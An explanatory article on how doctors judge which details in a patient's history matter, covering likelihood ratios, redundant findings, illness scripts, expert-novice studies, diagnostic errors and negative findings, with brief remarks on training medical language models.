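# How doctors judge which patient details matter, and what this means for training medical AI

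## What a patient history contains and how a finding is weighed

A medical history is a clinician's account of a patient's illness and background, gathered mostly by asking questions. The history, physical examination and test results together form the case, which the doctor uses to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. A finding is any single piece of information in the case, such as a symptom, a sign, a laboratory value or a fact about the patient's life. The doctor uses the findings to build a differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could still explain the problem, and then tries to shorten the list.

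Doctors reach most diagnoses from the history. *Clinical Reasoning*, a University of Washington textbook for medical students, describes a 1975 study in which doctors named their leading diagnosis after the history, again after the examination and again after the tests. They were right after the history alone in 82% of cases. The examination settled another 9% and the tests the last 9%. A repeat of the study in the 1990s, when tests were much easier to get, had about the same results. StatPearls (2026), an online reference work for clinicians, puts the share diagnosed from the history at up to 74%. A history also contains many details that have no bearing on the diagnosis, and StatPearls classes treating every element as equally relevant as a "context error". Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can make the same error when they read a patient's record, and researchers are trying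 to train them to avoid it.

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after three days of worsening breathlessness. She has had heart failure before, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood and fluid backs up into the lungs and legs. She has no fever. The doctor listens for a third heart sound, which would suggest an overloaded heart, and does not hear one. Her record has listed a penicillin allergy since childhood. She is a retired teacher and lives alone on a third floor. The main possible diagnoses are heart failure and pneumonia.

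Telling the two apart can matter a great deal. *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly* (Ray, Birolleau and colleagues, 2006) followed 514 patients aged 65 or over who arrived at a Paris emergency department with acute respiratory failure. In 32% of them, the first treatment left out something that the final diagnosis called for, such as a diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid) or a nitrate for heart failure, or an antibiotic for pneumonia. Of those patients, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the rest. The link held after adjustment for several markers of severity, but the study was observational, so the patients with confusing cases may also have been sicker.

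### The parts of a case

A written case usually opens with the chief complaint, the problem that brought the patient in. According to Walker, Hall and Hurst's *Clinical Methods* (1990), a textbook on the history and examination, clinicians often form their first hypotheses from age, sex and chief complaint alone. For example, "Woman, 68, breathless" is enough to make a doctor consider heart and lung problems.

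The history of the present illness then adds detail to that complaint. *Clinical Methods* treats chronology as central. For example, disabling headaches that have come and gone for 22 years mean something different from the same headaches over the last two weeks. The history then covers severity, including what the illness stops the patient from doing, and the circumstances that bring the symptom on, relieve it, worsen it or accompany it. The doctor would ask the breathless woman how far she can walk, whether her breathing is worse when she lies flat, whether she wakes at night gasping, and whether she has been coughing anything up.

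Past illnesses and operations show what the patient is prone to. *Diagnosis of Acute Heart Failure in the Emergency Department* (Long, Koyfman and Gottlieb, 2019) reports that more than 80% of patients admitted to hospital with acute heart failure have had heart failure before. That makes the woman's past important. But people with past heart failure also get breathless for other reasons, so how much such a history should raise a doctor's suspicion also depends on how common it is among breathless patients who turn out to have something else.

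Doctors ask for a list of medicines mainly to avoid dangerous combinations, but the list can also reveal conditions that the patient forgot or did not think of as illnesses. StatPearls gives the example of someone on several vitamins and supplements, which may point to past weight-loss surgery. The list can also help explain the present illness, since Long and colleagues include missed heart medicines and drug side effects among the triggers of acute heart failure. In StatPearls, the primary goal of a history is to understand the patient's health, and a secondary goal is to collect information that prevents harm during treatment. Asking about drug allergies mostly serves the secondary goal. Many patients are wrongly labeled as allergic to a drug, especially to penicillin and related antibiotics.

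Family history points to inherited risks such as early heart disease, certain cancers or blood disorders. For a woman of 68 with known heart failure, it will probably add little. Social history covers work, housing, education, access to care, alcohol and other substances, travel and sexual health. Much of it guides the plan of care more than the diagnosis. For example, living alone on a third floor affects whether the woman can safely go home. But sometimes a social fact rules out a disease or makes one more likely. A feverish patient who has never travelled outside the American Northwest cannot have malaria, as *Clinical Reasoning* points out, and recent time in prison makes tuberculosis more likely.

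The doctor then goes through a symptom checklist called the review of systems, asking about each organ system in turn to catch what the patient did not mention. The resulting record lists many symptoms the patient does not have, a few of which matter a great deal. *Clinical Methods* recommends a narrower version for testing a hypothesis, with questions about the organ system already under suspicion. Those questions are more likely to turn something up, make up for the doctor's imperfect memory of disease patterns, and give the doctor time to think.

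The physical examination adds signs, which are what the doctor can see, feel or hear. With this patient, the doctor would look at the neck veins and legs and listen to the lungs for crackles. According to *Clinical Reasoning*, a doctor who already suspects a particular heart problem is much more likely to notice a soft murmur than one going through a complete routine. Tests come last, and would include here a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram and a blood level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Doctors mostly use tests to confirm or reject hypotheses they already have, and *Clinical Methods* reports that positive laboratory results add very few new ones.

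### The likelihood ratio

Each answer a patient gives and each sign a doctor observes can count as a diagnostic test, in principle no different from a blood test. A single answer seldom rules a disease in or out, but it shifts the probability, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. The ratio is the probability of a finding in patients with the condition divided by its probability in patients without it. It is written LR+ when the finding is present and LR− when the finding is absent. Both values are calculated from sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition who have the finding, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition who do not have the finding.

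LR+ = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A finding with a likelihood ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, and one with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. A ratio close to 1 means that the finding is about as common in people with the condition as in people without it, so it barely changes the likelihood of the condition, however striking it looks.

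To apply a ratio, the doctor first turns the probability into odds, the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that she does not. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is then a single multiplication:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose the doctor first estimates that the 68-year-old woman has a 40% chance of heart failure. The odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Earlier heart failure has an LR+ of 5.8, so this one detail from her history raises the odds to 0.67 × 5.8, or 3.87. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, which is 3.87 ÷ 4.87, or about 79%.

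The same sum is easier to believe with people in it. Take 1,000 breathless patients, 400 of whom have heart failure. Sensitivity for this finding is 60%, so 240 of the 400 have had heart failure before. Specificity is 90%, so 60 of the other 600 have had it too. That makes 300 patients with a history like hers, and 240 of them, or 80%, have heart failure now. (The small difference from 79% arises because researchers pool ratios and percentages across studies separately.)

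The 40% is a judgement, but not an arbitrary one. In the Paris study, 43% of the patients had fluid in the lungs from heart failure and 35% had pneumonia. Those patients were older and sicker than the invented one, with an average age of 80, and the mix of illnesses varies between emergency departments. Martindale, Wakai and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing Acute Heart Failure in the Emergency Department*, pooled the research on breathless emergency patients and found that the share with acute heart failure ranged from 29% in one study to 79% in another. Two doctors who give a finding the same weight can therefore reach very different probabilities if they start from different ones. Earlier heart failure raises a starting probability of 29% to 70%, and one of 79% to 96%.

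The Paris figures also add up to well over 100% once chronic lung disease and clots in the lung are included, because nearly half of the patients had more than one diagnosis. In 38 patients, pneumonia accompanied the heart failure and was among its evident causes. The odds in the calculation therefore compare heart failure with no heart failure, rather than with pneumonia. If the probability of heart failure is 79%, the probability of pneumonia can still be higher than 21%.

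The 5.8 appears in *Correlation between clinicians-assigned weights to findings and their diagnostic odd ratio* (Soltani, Saeidifard and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed doctors at a heart failure symposium in Tehran and compared their weighting of 18 findings with measured values. Those values came from a systematic review in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. The review, *Does This Dyspneic Patient in the Emergency Department Have Congestive Heart Failure?* (Wang, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2005), selected 22 studies of adults who came to an emergency department short of breath from 815 publications, and pooled the 18 of sufficient quality. Seven of them supplied the figure for earlier heart failure, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.0. For the woman, that interval gives a probability of 73% to 84%.

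Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the underlying studies. No single test proves heart failure, so in each study one or more doctors decided afterwards who had had it by reading the charts, which included the history and examination. A reviewer who sees "previous heart failure" may lean towards calling the new episode heart failure as well, which makes the finding look more accurate than it is. Wang and colleagues think the effect on any one finding is small because the reviewers drew on so many sources. They also report that in many of the studies the reviewers disagreed about up to 10% of patients.

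Later estimates are lower. Martindale and colleagues put the ratio for a third heart sound at 4.0, compared with 11 in the 2005 review. Long and colleagues list the same 4.0 in their 2019 table, along with a ratio of 2.7 for a history of heart failure. The confidence interval for that 2.7 runs from 2.0 to 3.7 and does not overlap with the older interval.

| Finding present | LR+ in Wang and colleagues | Probability from a 40% start | LR+ in Long and colleagues | Probability from a 40% start |
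|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier heart failure | 5.8 | 79% | 2.7 | 64% |
| Third heart sound | 11 | 88% | 4.0 | 73% |
| Distended neck veins | 5.1 | 77% | 2.8 | 65% |
| Crackles in the lungs | 2.8 | 65% | 1.8 | 55% |
| Swollen legs | 2.3 | 61% | 1.9 | 56% |

The two sets of values rank the findings in nearly the same order but justify different levels of confidence. With the newer ratio, the woman's history gives a probability of 64% instead of 79%, which leaves considerably more room for other explanations. The 2005 values are still the natural choice for a comparison with the Tehran doctors, as long as the 79% isn't treated as settled.

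A likelihood ratio also depends on the group of patients. Wang and colleagues give separate figures, from one study, for breathless patients who already had asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Breathlessness on lying flat has an LR+ of 2.2 for heart failure among emergency patients in general, but 1.3 among those with lung disease. Its sensitivity is higher in the lung disease group, at 70% against 50%, but it also occurs in 56% of lung patients without heart failure, compared with 23% of all emergency patients without heart failure. A doctor who learns that the woman has chronic lung disease from smoking would have to revise how much weight to give her other symptoms.

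### Redundant findings

*Likelihood ratios*, a guide to their use in daily practice, gives a rule for combining several findings, which is to multiply the starting odds by each finding's likelihood ratio in turn. The result is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent. This means that among patients who have the disease, knowing about one finding does not change the chance of another, and the same is true among patients who do not have it.

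Signs of heart failure often don't meet that condition. When the right side of the heart fails, pressure rises in the large veins that lead back to it, and Long and colleagues trace both distended neck veins and swollen legs to that pressure. For simplicity, suppose the doctor found both signs in the 68-year-old woman before hearing about her past. The starting odds are 0.67. The neck veins (5.1) raise them to 3.4, or 77%, and the swollen legs (2.3) raise them to 7.8, or 89%. But if both signs have the same cause, the legs add little new evidence, and the probability should stay close to 77%. Counting both signs in full would wrongly lower the chance that she doesn't have heart failure from 23% to 11%.

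Counting patients shows where the multiplication goes wrong. The first two rows below use the sensitivities and specificities that Wang and colleagues report. The last row is an invented example of heavy overlap.

| | Per 100 patients with heart failure | Per 100 patients without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distended neck veins | 39 | 8 | 4.9 |
| Swollen legs | 50 | 22 | 2.3 |
| Both, if independent | 19.5 | 1.8 | 11 |
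| Both, with heavy overlap | 36 | 7 | 5.1 |

If full neck veins and swollen legs were independent among heart failure patients, only half of those with full neck veins would also have swollen legs, the same proportion as among heart failure patients overall. In the last row, nearly all of them do. So do nearly all of the patients who have full neck veins for some other reason, because whatever is holding fluid back in their bodies also makes their legs swell. Once the doctor has seen the neck veins, swollen legs barely help to tell the two groups apart. They are a redundant detail because they add almost no further evidence, even though they are real, abnormal and typical of the disease.

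Wang and colleagues warn under their tables that the ratios are not independent and should not be multiplied in series. One of their example patients shows why. She is 70 and has, among other things, earlier heart failure, a previous heart attack, a third heart sound, full neck veins, crackles, swollen legs and an enlarged heart on the X-ray. They list ten findings that favour heart failure and one, wheezing, that counts slightly against it. Multiplying the eleven ratios gives about 240,000. Starting from a 40% probability, that would put the odds at around 160,000 to 1, which is far too certain for a diagnosis on which expert reviewers can disagree in one case out of ten. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that the overall picture is suggestive enough to diagnose her without further tests, which is a sound reading of the same evidence.

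Most real findings partly overlap, and with enough patients researchers can estimate by how much. *Symptoms and signs of lung cancer prior to diagnosis*, a case–control study of American health records, reports each symptom's odds ratio for lung cancer, a measure related to the likelihood ratio, first alone and then with the other symptoms included in the analysis. Including them reduced the odds ratio for shortness of breath from 6.0 to 1.9, for cough from 11.1 to 4.7, and for coughing up blood from 14.5 to 3.5. All three were still associated with lung cancer, but much of the information each had seemed to add was already provided by the other symptoms.

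*Comparison of predictive models for hepatitis C co-infection among HIV patients*, a study from Cambodia, uses a standard method for building such shrinkage into the arithmetic, named after Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones. The method fits all the findings together in one regression and estimates a shrinkage factor, β, for each. The adjusted ratio is the crude ratio raised to the power β, so a β of 1 leaves the ratio unchanged and a β of 0 makes it 1, which removes the finding's effect. If the swollen legs had a β of 0.5 and the neck veins kept their full weight, the ratio for the legs would shrink from 2.3 to about 1.5. The woman's probability would then be 84%, between the 77% for completely redundant findings and the 89% for findings with no redundancy. The method needs data on how the findings occur together, though, and Wang and colleagues found no studies of combinations of history and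 examination findings for heart failure.

Redundancy also depends on which disease is in question. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, which describes a diagnostic program, gives the example of a painful, swollen, red knee. In arthritis, the three findings overlap heavily because they are all signs of the same inflammation. A slipped disc in the lower back can also cause knee pain, but without swelling or redness. So a doctor choosing between the two learns something new from the swelling even after hearing about the pain, but the redness adds much less once the swelling is known. No one could label swelling as redundant or informative without specifying what else the doctor already knew and which conditions were still possible.

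### How a language model takes in a case

A language model receives the case as text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation mix information from the other tokens into each list, and the model then gives a probability for every possible next token. It repeats this step to produce an answer one token at a time. "Earlier heart failure" and "retired teacher" enter in the same form, with no likelihood ratio attached. How much each affects the answer depends on the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers set by training on huge amounts of text. Swollen legs recorded in four successive notes are one finding, but they appear four times in the text, and nothing in the design guarantees that the model counts them only once.

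Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of examples, such as cases paired with specialists' answers, and adjusts the parameters to make similar answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. With both methods, the model learns only what the examples or scores contain. Suppose a doctor marks the penicillin allergy "irrelevant" while deciding between heart failure and pneumonia, but the training example omits the question the doctor was answering. The model may then learn to ignore the allergy when someone asks which antibiotic to give. If only the final diagnosis is scored, "heart failure" gets full marks whether the model relied on the woman's history or counted the same fluid as three separate pieces of evidence.

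## How experienced doctors select the details that matter

A doctor usually thinks of a few possible diagnoses within minutes, looks for findings that would tell them apart, and sums up the case in a sentence. The diagnoses that come to mind first therefore heavily influence what the doctor notices, asks about and writes down. Probably only a minority of doctors use Bayes' theorem to work out a patient's odds in daily practice, according to Elstein and Schwarz's *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (2002), a review of psychological research.

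### From the first cues to a short list

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University in Canada watched experienced doctors and medical students work through simulated consultations. The Michigan group asked them to think aloud. The McMaster group played them a video of the consultation afterwards and asked what they had been thinking. Norman recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* (2005) that in both studies the doctors and students had several hypotheses within a few minutes, and gathered further information to confirm or exclude them.

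Doctors can start forming a diagnosis from very little information. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care visits and found that the chief complaint alone led the doctor to the correct hypothesis in 78% of them. The rest of the history did so in another 16%. The physical examination and rapid laboratory tests added few correct hypotheses and were more useful for eliminating wrong ones. The correct hypothesis was only one of the possibilities the doctor had in mind, so the doctor still had to choose between them.

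The 68-year-old woman's earlier heart failure makes her doctor think of heart failure first and pneumonia second.

### Illness scripts

Psychologists explain this quick recall with the illness script, a doctor's stored picture of a disease. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1996), in *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component*, describe three parts. The enabling conditions are facts about the patient that change the chance of having the disease, such as age, sex, past illnesses, medicines, occupation and habits. The fault is what goes wrong in the body. The consequences are the complaints, signs and symptoms that follow. Simplified scripts for the woman's two main possibilities might look like this:

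| Part of the script | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | Older age, earlier heart failure, a past heart attack, missed heart medicines | Older age, smoking, chronic lung disease, recent flu |
| Fault | The heart pumps too little blood and fluid backs up | An infection inflames part of the lung |
| Consequences | Breathlessness that is worse lying flat, swollen legs, full neck veins, a third heart sound | Fever, cough with phlegm, crackles over one part of the lung |

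In *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015) describe a doctor seeing a young woman who is clutching the left side of her head and says her headache started slowly. The doctor thinks of migraine without deliberate effort, so he expects severe, throbbing pain and sensitivity to light, and he asks about them. If she has them, he may assume without asking that sleep relieves the headache. But if she has a fever, which he did not expect with migraine, he thinks of a brain abscess and looks for findings that would distinguish the two.

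The doctor treating the breathless woman can work in the same way. To check for heart failure, the doctor can ask whether she is more breathless lying flat and listen for a third heart sound. To check for pneumonia, the doctor can take her temperature and ask about phlegm. Crackles in the lungs would fit both diseases, so their location matters more than their presence. Her lack of fever counts somewhat against pneumonia, and the missing third heart sound counts against heart failure. The penicillin allergy and the third-floor flat are not part of either script, so a doctor thinking only about the diagnosis would overlook both.

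The migraine example also shows why a doctor's notes are an imperfect guide to what was relevant. The doctor skipped the question about sleep because he thought he already knew the answer. Someone reading the notes later could not tell whether he had skipped it for that reason or because he considered sleep irrelevant. Lubarsky and colleagues advise teachers to explain to students which features the teachers themselves are taking for granted.

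### Why background facts can be essential

Enabling conditions are useful because the doctor often knows them before asking any questions, and because they change how likely each disease is. They don't have to cause the patient's illness. Custers and colleagues give the example of alcoholism, which raises the chance of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, even though the two may be unrelated in a given person. The woman's career as a teacher adds little to the diagnosis of her breathlessness, but if she had spent it in a shipyard that used asbestos, the doctor would also have to consider lung disease caused by asbestos.

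Experienced doctors seem to make better use of a patient's background. *Expert/Novice differences in Diagnostic Medical Cognition* (Cuthbert, duBoulay and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which family doctors saw a patient's picture, job, past diseases, medicines and marital status, followed by the complaint. The experienced doctors diagnosed 38% of cases correctly, compared with 27% for the novices, and remembered 40% more of the background. In a later experiment without the background, the experienced doctors did no better than the novices. Custers and colleagues cite a related comparison in which adding background to a bare complaint improved accuracy by about 37% among recent graduates and 75% among experienced family doctors.

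Even the experienced doctors were wrong most of the time because these experiments tested the first moments of a consultation. Much of their advantage at that stage came from biographical details that seem irrelevant.

Details such as a patient's occupation can also mislead doctors. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, cite an experiment in which resemblance to an earlier case influenced the diagnosis even when the shared feature, such as occupation, had no diagnostic value. A patient's occupation is good evidence when it changes the probability of a disease, but a distraction when it merely reminds the doctor of someone else who had that disease.

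### The one-sentence summary

As the case becomes clearer, the doctor summarizes it in what teachers call a problem representation, usually a single sentence. *Optimizing clinical reasoning during the diagnostic process* (2025), a conference report in the American College of Physicians' magazine I.M. Matters, lists three components: the clinical context, the pattern over time and the key findings. For the breathless woman, the sentence might be "A 68-year-old woman with known heart failure has acute, worsening breathlessness without fever."

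Doctors translate a patient's account into general terms, such as "acute" for "three days", using paired descriptors called semantic qualifiers. *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* (Corazza, Lenti and Howdle, 2020) lists acute or chronic, mild or severe, single or multiple, and continuous or recurrent. Each pair helps to divide up the possible diagnoses. For example, if a patient's knee swelled up overnight, the doctor describes it as acute swelling of a single large joint, which suggests infection or gout much more than a disease that slowly affects many small joints.

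The sentence about the woman serves only the diagnosis. A doctor choosing an antibiotic or planning her return home would need a different one.

Writing a good summary appears to depend partly on experience. I.M. Matters reports on a 2024 study in which junior clinicians' summaries included more of the patient's other illnesses, and more irrelevant ones, than experts' summaries did. About 25% of the junior clinicians and 14% of the experts included something inaccurate. Yet the two groups diagnosed equally accurately. In both groups, clinicians who kept to the three-part structure and included a descriptor of time diagnosed more accurately.

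That link could simply mean that people who understand a case also describe it well. An experiment by Nendaz and Bordage, cited in *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* (Nierenberg, Jennings and Nair, 2020), favours this explanation. Medical students in the experiment learned to use paired descriptors, but this alone did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

### Do experts gather less but more useful information?

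Some evidence suggests that experts ask fewer questions and choose them better. Nierenberg and colleagues cite an early simulation test in which experienced clinicians asked more useful questions than junior students, and a study in which experienced doctors remained as accurate when they had only ten minutes to gather information.

The best-known test of the idea, reported in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), gave a different result. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka, who led the Michigan State research, compared outstanding doctors with average ones and expected to find differences in how they worked. As Custers and colleagues summarise the results, the two groups sought similar amounts of information, formed their first hypothesis at about the same point and had similar numbers of hypotheses. They also uncovered similar shares of the available cues and similar numbers of critical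 findings.

Compared with novices, experts generated, in Norman's words, "not more, not quicker, but better hypotheses". Success on one case only weakly predicted success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, performance on one case accounts for only about 9% of the variation in performance on the next. The low correlations suggest that doctors do well on the diseases they know well. A general talent for asking the right questions should produce much higher correlations.

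Telling people when to form hypotheses doesn't seem to help much either. In *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, Sprafka (1973) gave three simulated cases to 30 students about to start their fourth year of medical school. She told some to form hypotheses early and others to withhold judgement until the end, and gave the rest no such instructions. The instructions had little overall effect on performance.

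Sisson, Donnelly and colleagues (1991) compared the first hypotheses of 32 practising physicians and 39 third-year students. Cuthbert and colleagues report that the students had more hypotheses, and more specific ones, though the two groups covered a similar range of disease categories. A doctor who starts with a broad idea such as "a heart problem" is less committed to one diagnosis than a doctor who starts with "a heart attack", and has more findings worth asking about.

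More recent work also suggests that how doctors use information matters more than how much they have. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* compared 60 cases that physicians solved correctly with 51 that they got wrong. They looked at similar numbers of test findings in both groups, but spent longer on them in the cases they solved. Their median confidence was 8 out of 10 whether they were right or wrong, so they had little sense of when they had missed something.

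### What experts remember from a case

Researchers have also studied selection by testing how much of a case people remember. Medical experts often recalled less than people with less training. Vimla Patel and G. J. Groen, who ran many of the early studies, reported that people at intermediate levels of training recalled more than either novices or experts. Researchers had expected medical experts to remember cases as well as chess experts remember positions. Chess experts who see a position from the middle of a game for five seconds can typically place about 80% of the pieces correctly afterwards.

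Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, tested this with five groups of 24 people: students from other health fields, who served as laypeople; second-year, fourth-year and sixth-year medical students; and internists, who are specialists in adult medicine. Each person had three and a half minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds to read a 270-word description of a patient with an infection of the inner lining of the heart. They then wrote down what they remembered and gave a diagnosis. The researchers divided the text into 71 small statements and counted how many each person reproduced. The intermediate group recalled the most, but this effect disappeared when reading time was short.

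One explanation, from Groen and Patel, is that experts filter out irrelevant details. Schmidt and Boshuizen propose another, called encapsulation, in which experts absorb many details into one larger concept. In their example, a drug user has a high fever, shaking chills, sweating, exhaustion, shortness of breath and a fast pulse. An internist may remember only that the patient had a "septic condition", meaning a severe reaction to infection. The internist doesn't mention the fever and chills, but used them to reach that conclusion. Students have to connect the same details one by one, so they take longer and remember more of the details. That would explain why the students' advantage vanished when they had to hurry.

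The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from experts' written accounts which details are relevant. A detail that experts leave out was probably unimportant if they filter, but it may have been decisive if they encapsulate.

The experiments don't fully settle the question. The 1993 study was small, with only eight people in each combination of training level and reading time. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) repeated most of that study with four cases and did not find the effect, although diagnostic accuracy again rose with expertise. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) did find the effect in dentistry, where fifth-year students recalled more than both younger students and experts.

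Evidence on whether experts discard irrelevant details is also mixed. According to Cuthbert and colleagues, Patel and Groen found that intermediates worked with information of both high and low relevance, while experts concentrated on the highly relevant. But when Patel and Groen compared cardiologists with surgeons and psychiatrists on a heart case, the groups did not differ in how much relevant or irrelevant material they recalled. In another experiment, people diagnosed cases from laboratory data and then took a surprise memory test. The experts remembered more than the students, including more of the non-critical values. Cuthbert and colleagues report that the researchers thought the experts may have been checking their diagnosis against the rest of the data.

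Filtering alone cannot explain that result. Experts take in the minor details too, at least in some tasks. In *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*, Rikers, Winkel and colleagues (2003) found that specialists differed from doctors working outside their specialty mainly in being faster and more accurate. The researchers had expected the two groups to focus on different parts of a case.

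### Doctors whom their colleagues admire

Most of the comparisons so far have been between doctors and students or between doctors from different specialties. Kumar, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians*, compared doctors within one department. They asked 82 internal medicine physicians at the University of Iowa which colleagues were expert diagnosticians, and 78 replied. Seventeen people received at least five nominations. All 17 completed a 41-item questionnaire about how they think, as did 19 of 25 randomly chosen colleagues. For each item, the doctors chose a point between two opposite statements, such as finding it hard to dismiss information as irrelevant and being quite happy to do so.

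| Measure | Nominated experts | Colleagues | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for and selecting illness scripts | 4.46 | 4.13 | 0.029 |
| Forming hypotheses | 4.71 | 4.45 | 0.095 |
| Gathering data | 4.46 | 4.13 | 0.21 |
| Summarising the problem | 4.57 | 4.38 | 0.45 |
| Total score | 187.2 | 175.8 | 0.077 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually count a result below 0.05 as significant. Only the difference in illness scripts was significant by that standard. The item about dismissing irrelevant information is one of the items on summarising the problem, where the experts and their colleagues differed least.

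The result for scripts fits the other research on expertise, but it is weak evidence by itself. If the four component scores were independent and the groups did not differ, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result. The nominated experts also had about four more years in practice on average. The questionnaire records how doctors believe they think and the nominations reflect their reputation, so neither measures how often they are right or which details they use. With only 36 people, the study could also have missed real differences in the other scores.

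### When the right diagnosis never makes the list

A short list of possible diagnoses saves time if it contains the right one. Custers and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which general practitioners almost always recognised the correct diagnosis if it was among their first hypotheses, but missed it in about six cases out of seven if it was not. Some of those cases were probably harder in other ways too, so the missing hypothesis may not explain every failure. But a doctor who never thinks of a disease has no reason to look for the findings that would reveal it.

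Suppose the breathless woman has a blood clot in her lung, but her doctor is considering only heart failure and pneumonia. The doctor asks about phlegm, fever and breathlessness when lying flat, but not about previous clots or cancer, which would help to reveal the real problem. The record then looks like a reasonable case of heart failure, because the doctor collected only the details that seemed relevant to those two diagnoses.

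Premature closure is stopping the search for a diagnosis too early and missing important information as a result. Anchoring is sticking to an existing diagnosis despite evidence against it. Corazza and colleagues illustrate both with a young woman who has chronic diarrhoea and anaemia from a lack of iron, and whose periods started late. Together these suggest coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut so that it absorbs nutrients poorly. A doctor who blames the anaemia on heavy periods because a gynaecologist once did is anchoring. Treating the diarrhoea and anaemia without testing for coeliac disease is premature closure. In either case, the doctor may see her late first period as old and unrelated, although it could also result from poor absorption.

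An early idea about the diagnosis can also change what doctors see. Cuthbert and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists read children's chest X-rays, some with a brief history suggesting bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. The history increased the number of signs they reported by roughly 25% to 50%, and experts were as susceptible as novices. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, interns considered an average of 1.85 diagnoses when the referral suggested none, 1.52 when it suggested the right one, and 1.42 when it suggested a wrong one. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but an experiment with 39 interns could have missed a modest effect.

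Elstein and Schwarz caution that researchers have concentrated on mistakes without establishing how common those mistakes are. They think expert reasoning is very likely to be right in most cases. They add that the first hypotheses for a complex problem often do not include the answer, so doctors need to revise the list as they learn more. According to Cuthbert and colleagues, second- and third-year students more often ignored or reinterpreted findings that contradicted their hypotheses, while fourth-year students more often changed the hypotheses.

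Researchers disagree about the cause of these errors. Some blame mental shortcuts and want to train doctors to notice their biases. Others, as Schmidt and Mamede explain, think doctors mainly err because they don't know enough about particular diseases. So far, the results of training favour the second view. Corazza and colleagues report that checklists, courses on bias and advice to slow down have not improved diagnosis. Schmidt and Mamede describe a programme that taught doctors which features distinguish diseases that look alike, and made them better at resisting bias.

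Melissa McNeil, a professor of medicine at Brown University, suggests a simpler check in I.M. Matters: "What fits? What doesn't fit? What's missing?" The breathless woman's earlier heart failure fits the leading diagnosis, and the absent third heart sound fits it less well. Information about clots or cancer is missing because nobody has asked about them.

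## When a negative finding matters, and how models handle it

A pertinent negative is a symptom, sign or risk factor whose absence changes the likelihood of a condition under consideration. The doctor listened to the 68-year-old woman's heart and heard no third heart sound, which barely qualifies as one. Hearing the sound would have been among the strongest evidence for heart failure, but the doctor learned almost nothing from its absence.

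### Separate weights for presence and absence

A doctor cannot work out a finding's LR− from its LR+. The table below uses the ratios that Wang and colleagues report for breathless emergency patients and starts from the same 40% chance of heart failure as before.

| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | Probability if present | LR− | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third heart sound | 13% | 99% | 11 | 88% | 0.88 | 37% |
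| Breathlessness on exertion | 84% | 34% | 1.3 | 46% | 0.48 | 24% |
| Wheezing | 22% | 58% | 0.52 | 26% | 1.3 | 46% |
| Raised BNP (100 pg/mL or more) | 93% | 66% | 2.7 | 64% | 0.11 | 7% |

Not hearing a third heart sound barely lowers the probability of heart failure, because most patients with heart failure don't have the sound. Suppose 400 of 1,000 breathless patients have heart failure. Doctors would hear the sound in 52 of them and in 6 of the other 600. Of the 942 patients without the sound, 348 would have heart failure, which is 37%, compared with 40% of the whole group.

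For breathlessness on exertion, by contrast, absence is more informative than presence. So many breathless patients have this symptom, whatever their illness, that its presence is only weak evidence of heart failure. But only 64 of the 400 patients with heart failure would lack it, compared with 204 of the other 600, so just 24% of the patients who lack it would have heart failure.

The absence of a finding is informative only when the finding is common in the disease. The negative likelihood ratio (LR−) is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, and specificity cannot exceed 1, so LR− cannot be lower than 1 − sensitivity. For a sound that doctors hear in 13% of heart failure patients, the lowest possible LR− is 0.87, and the measured value is 0.88. To reach an LR− of 0.2, which would cut the odds of disease to a fifth, a finding has to occur in at least 80% of patients with the disease. Breathlessness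 on exertion occurs in 84% of heart failure patients, but its LR− is 0.48 because it also occurs in 66% of patients without heart failure.

An absent finding can also make a disease more likely. Wheezing counts against heart failure because it often comes from lung disease, so the absence of wheezing raises the probability of heart failure slightly, from 40% to 46%. A model that treated every "no" as evidence against the leading diagnosis would wrongly lower that probability.

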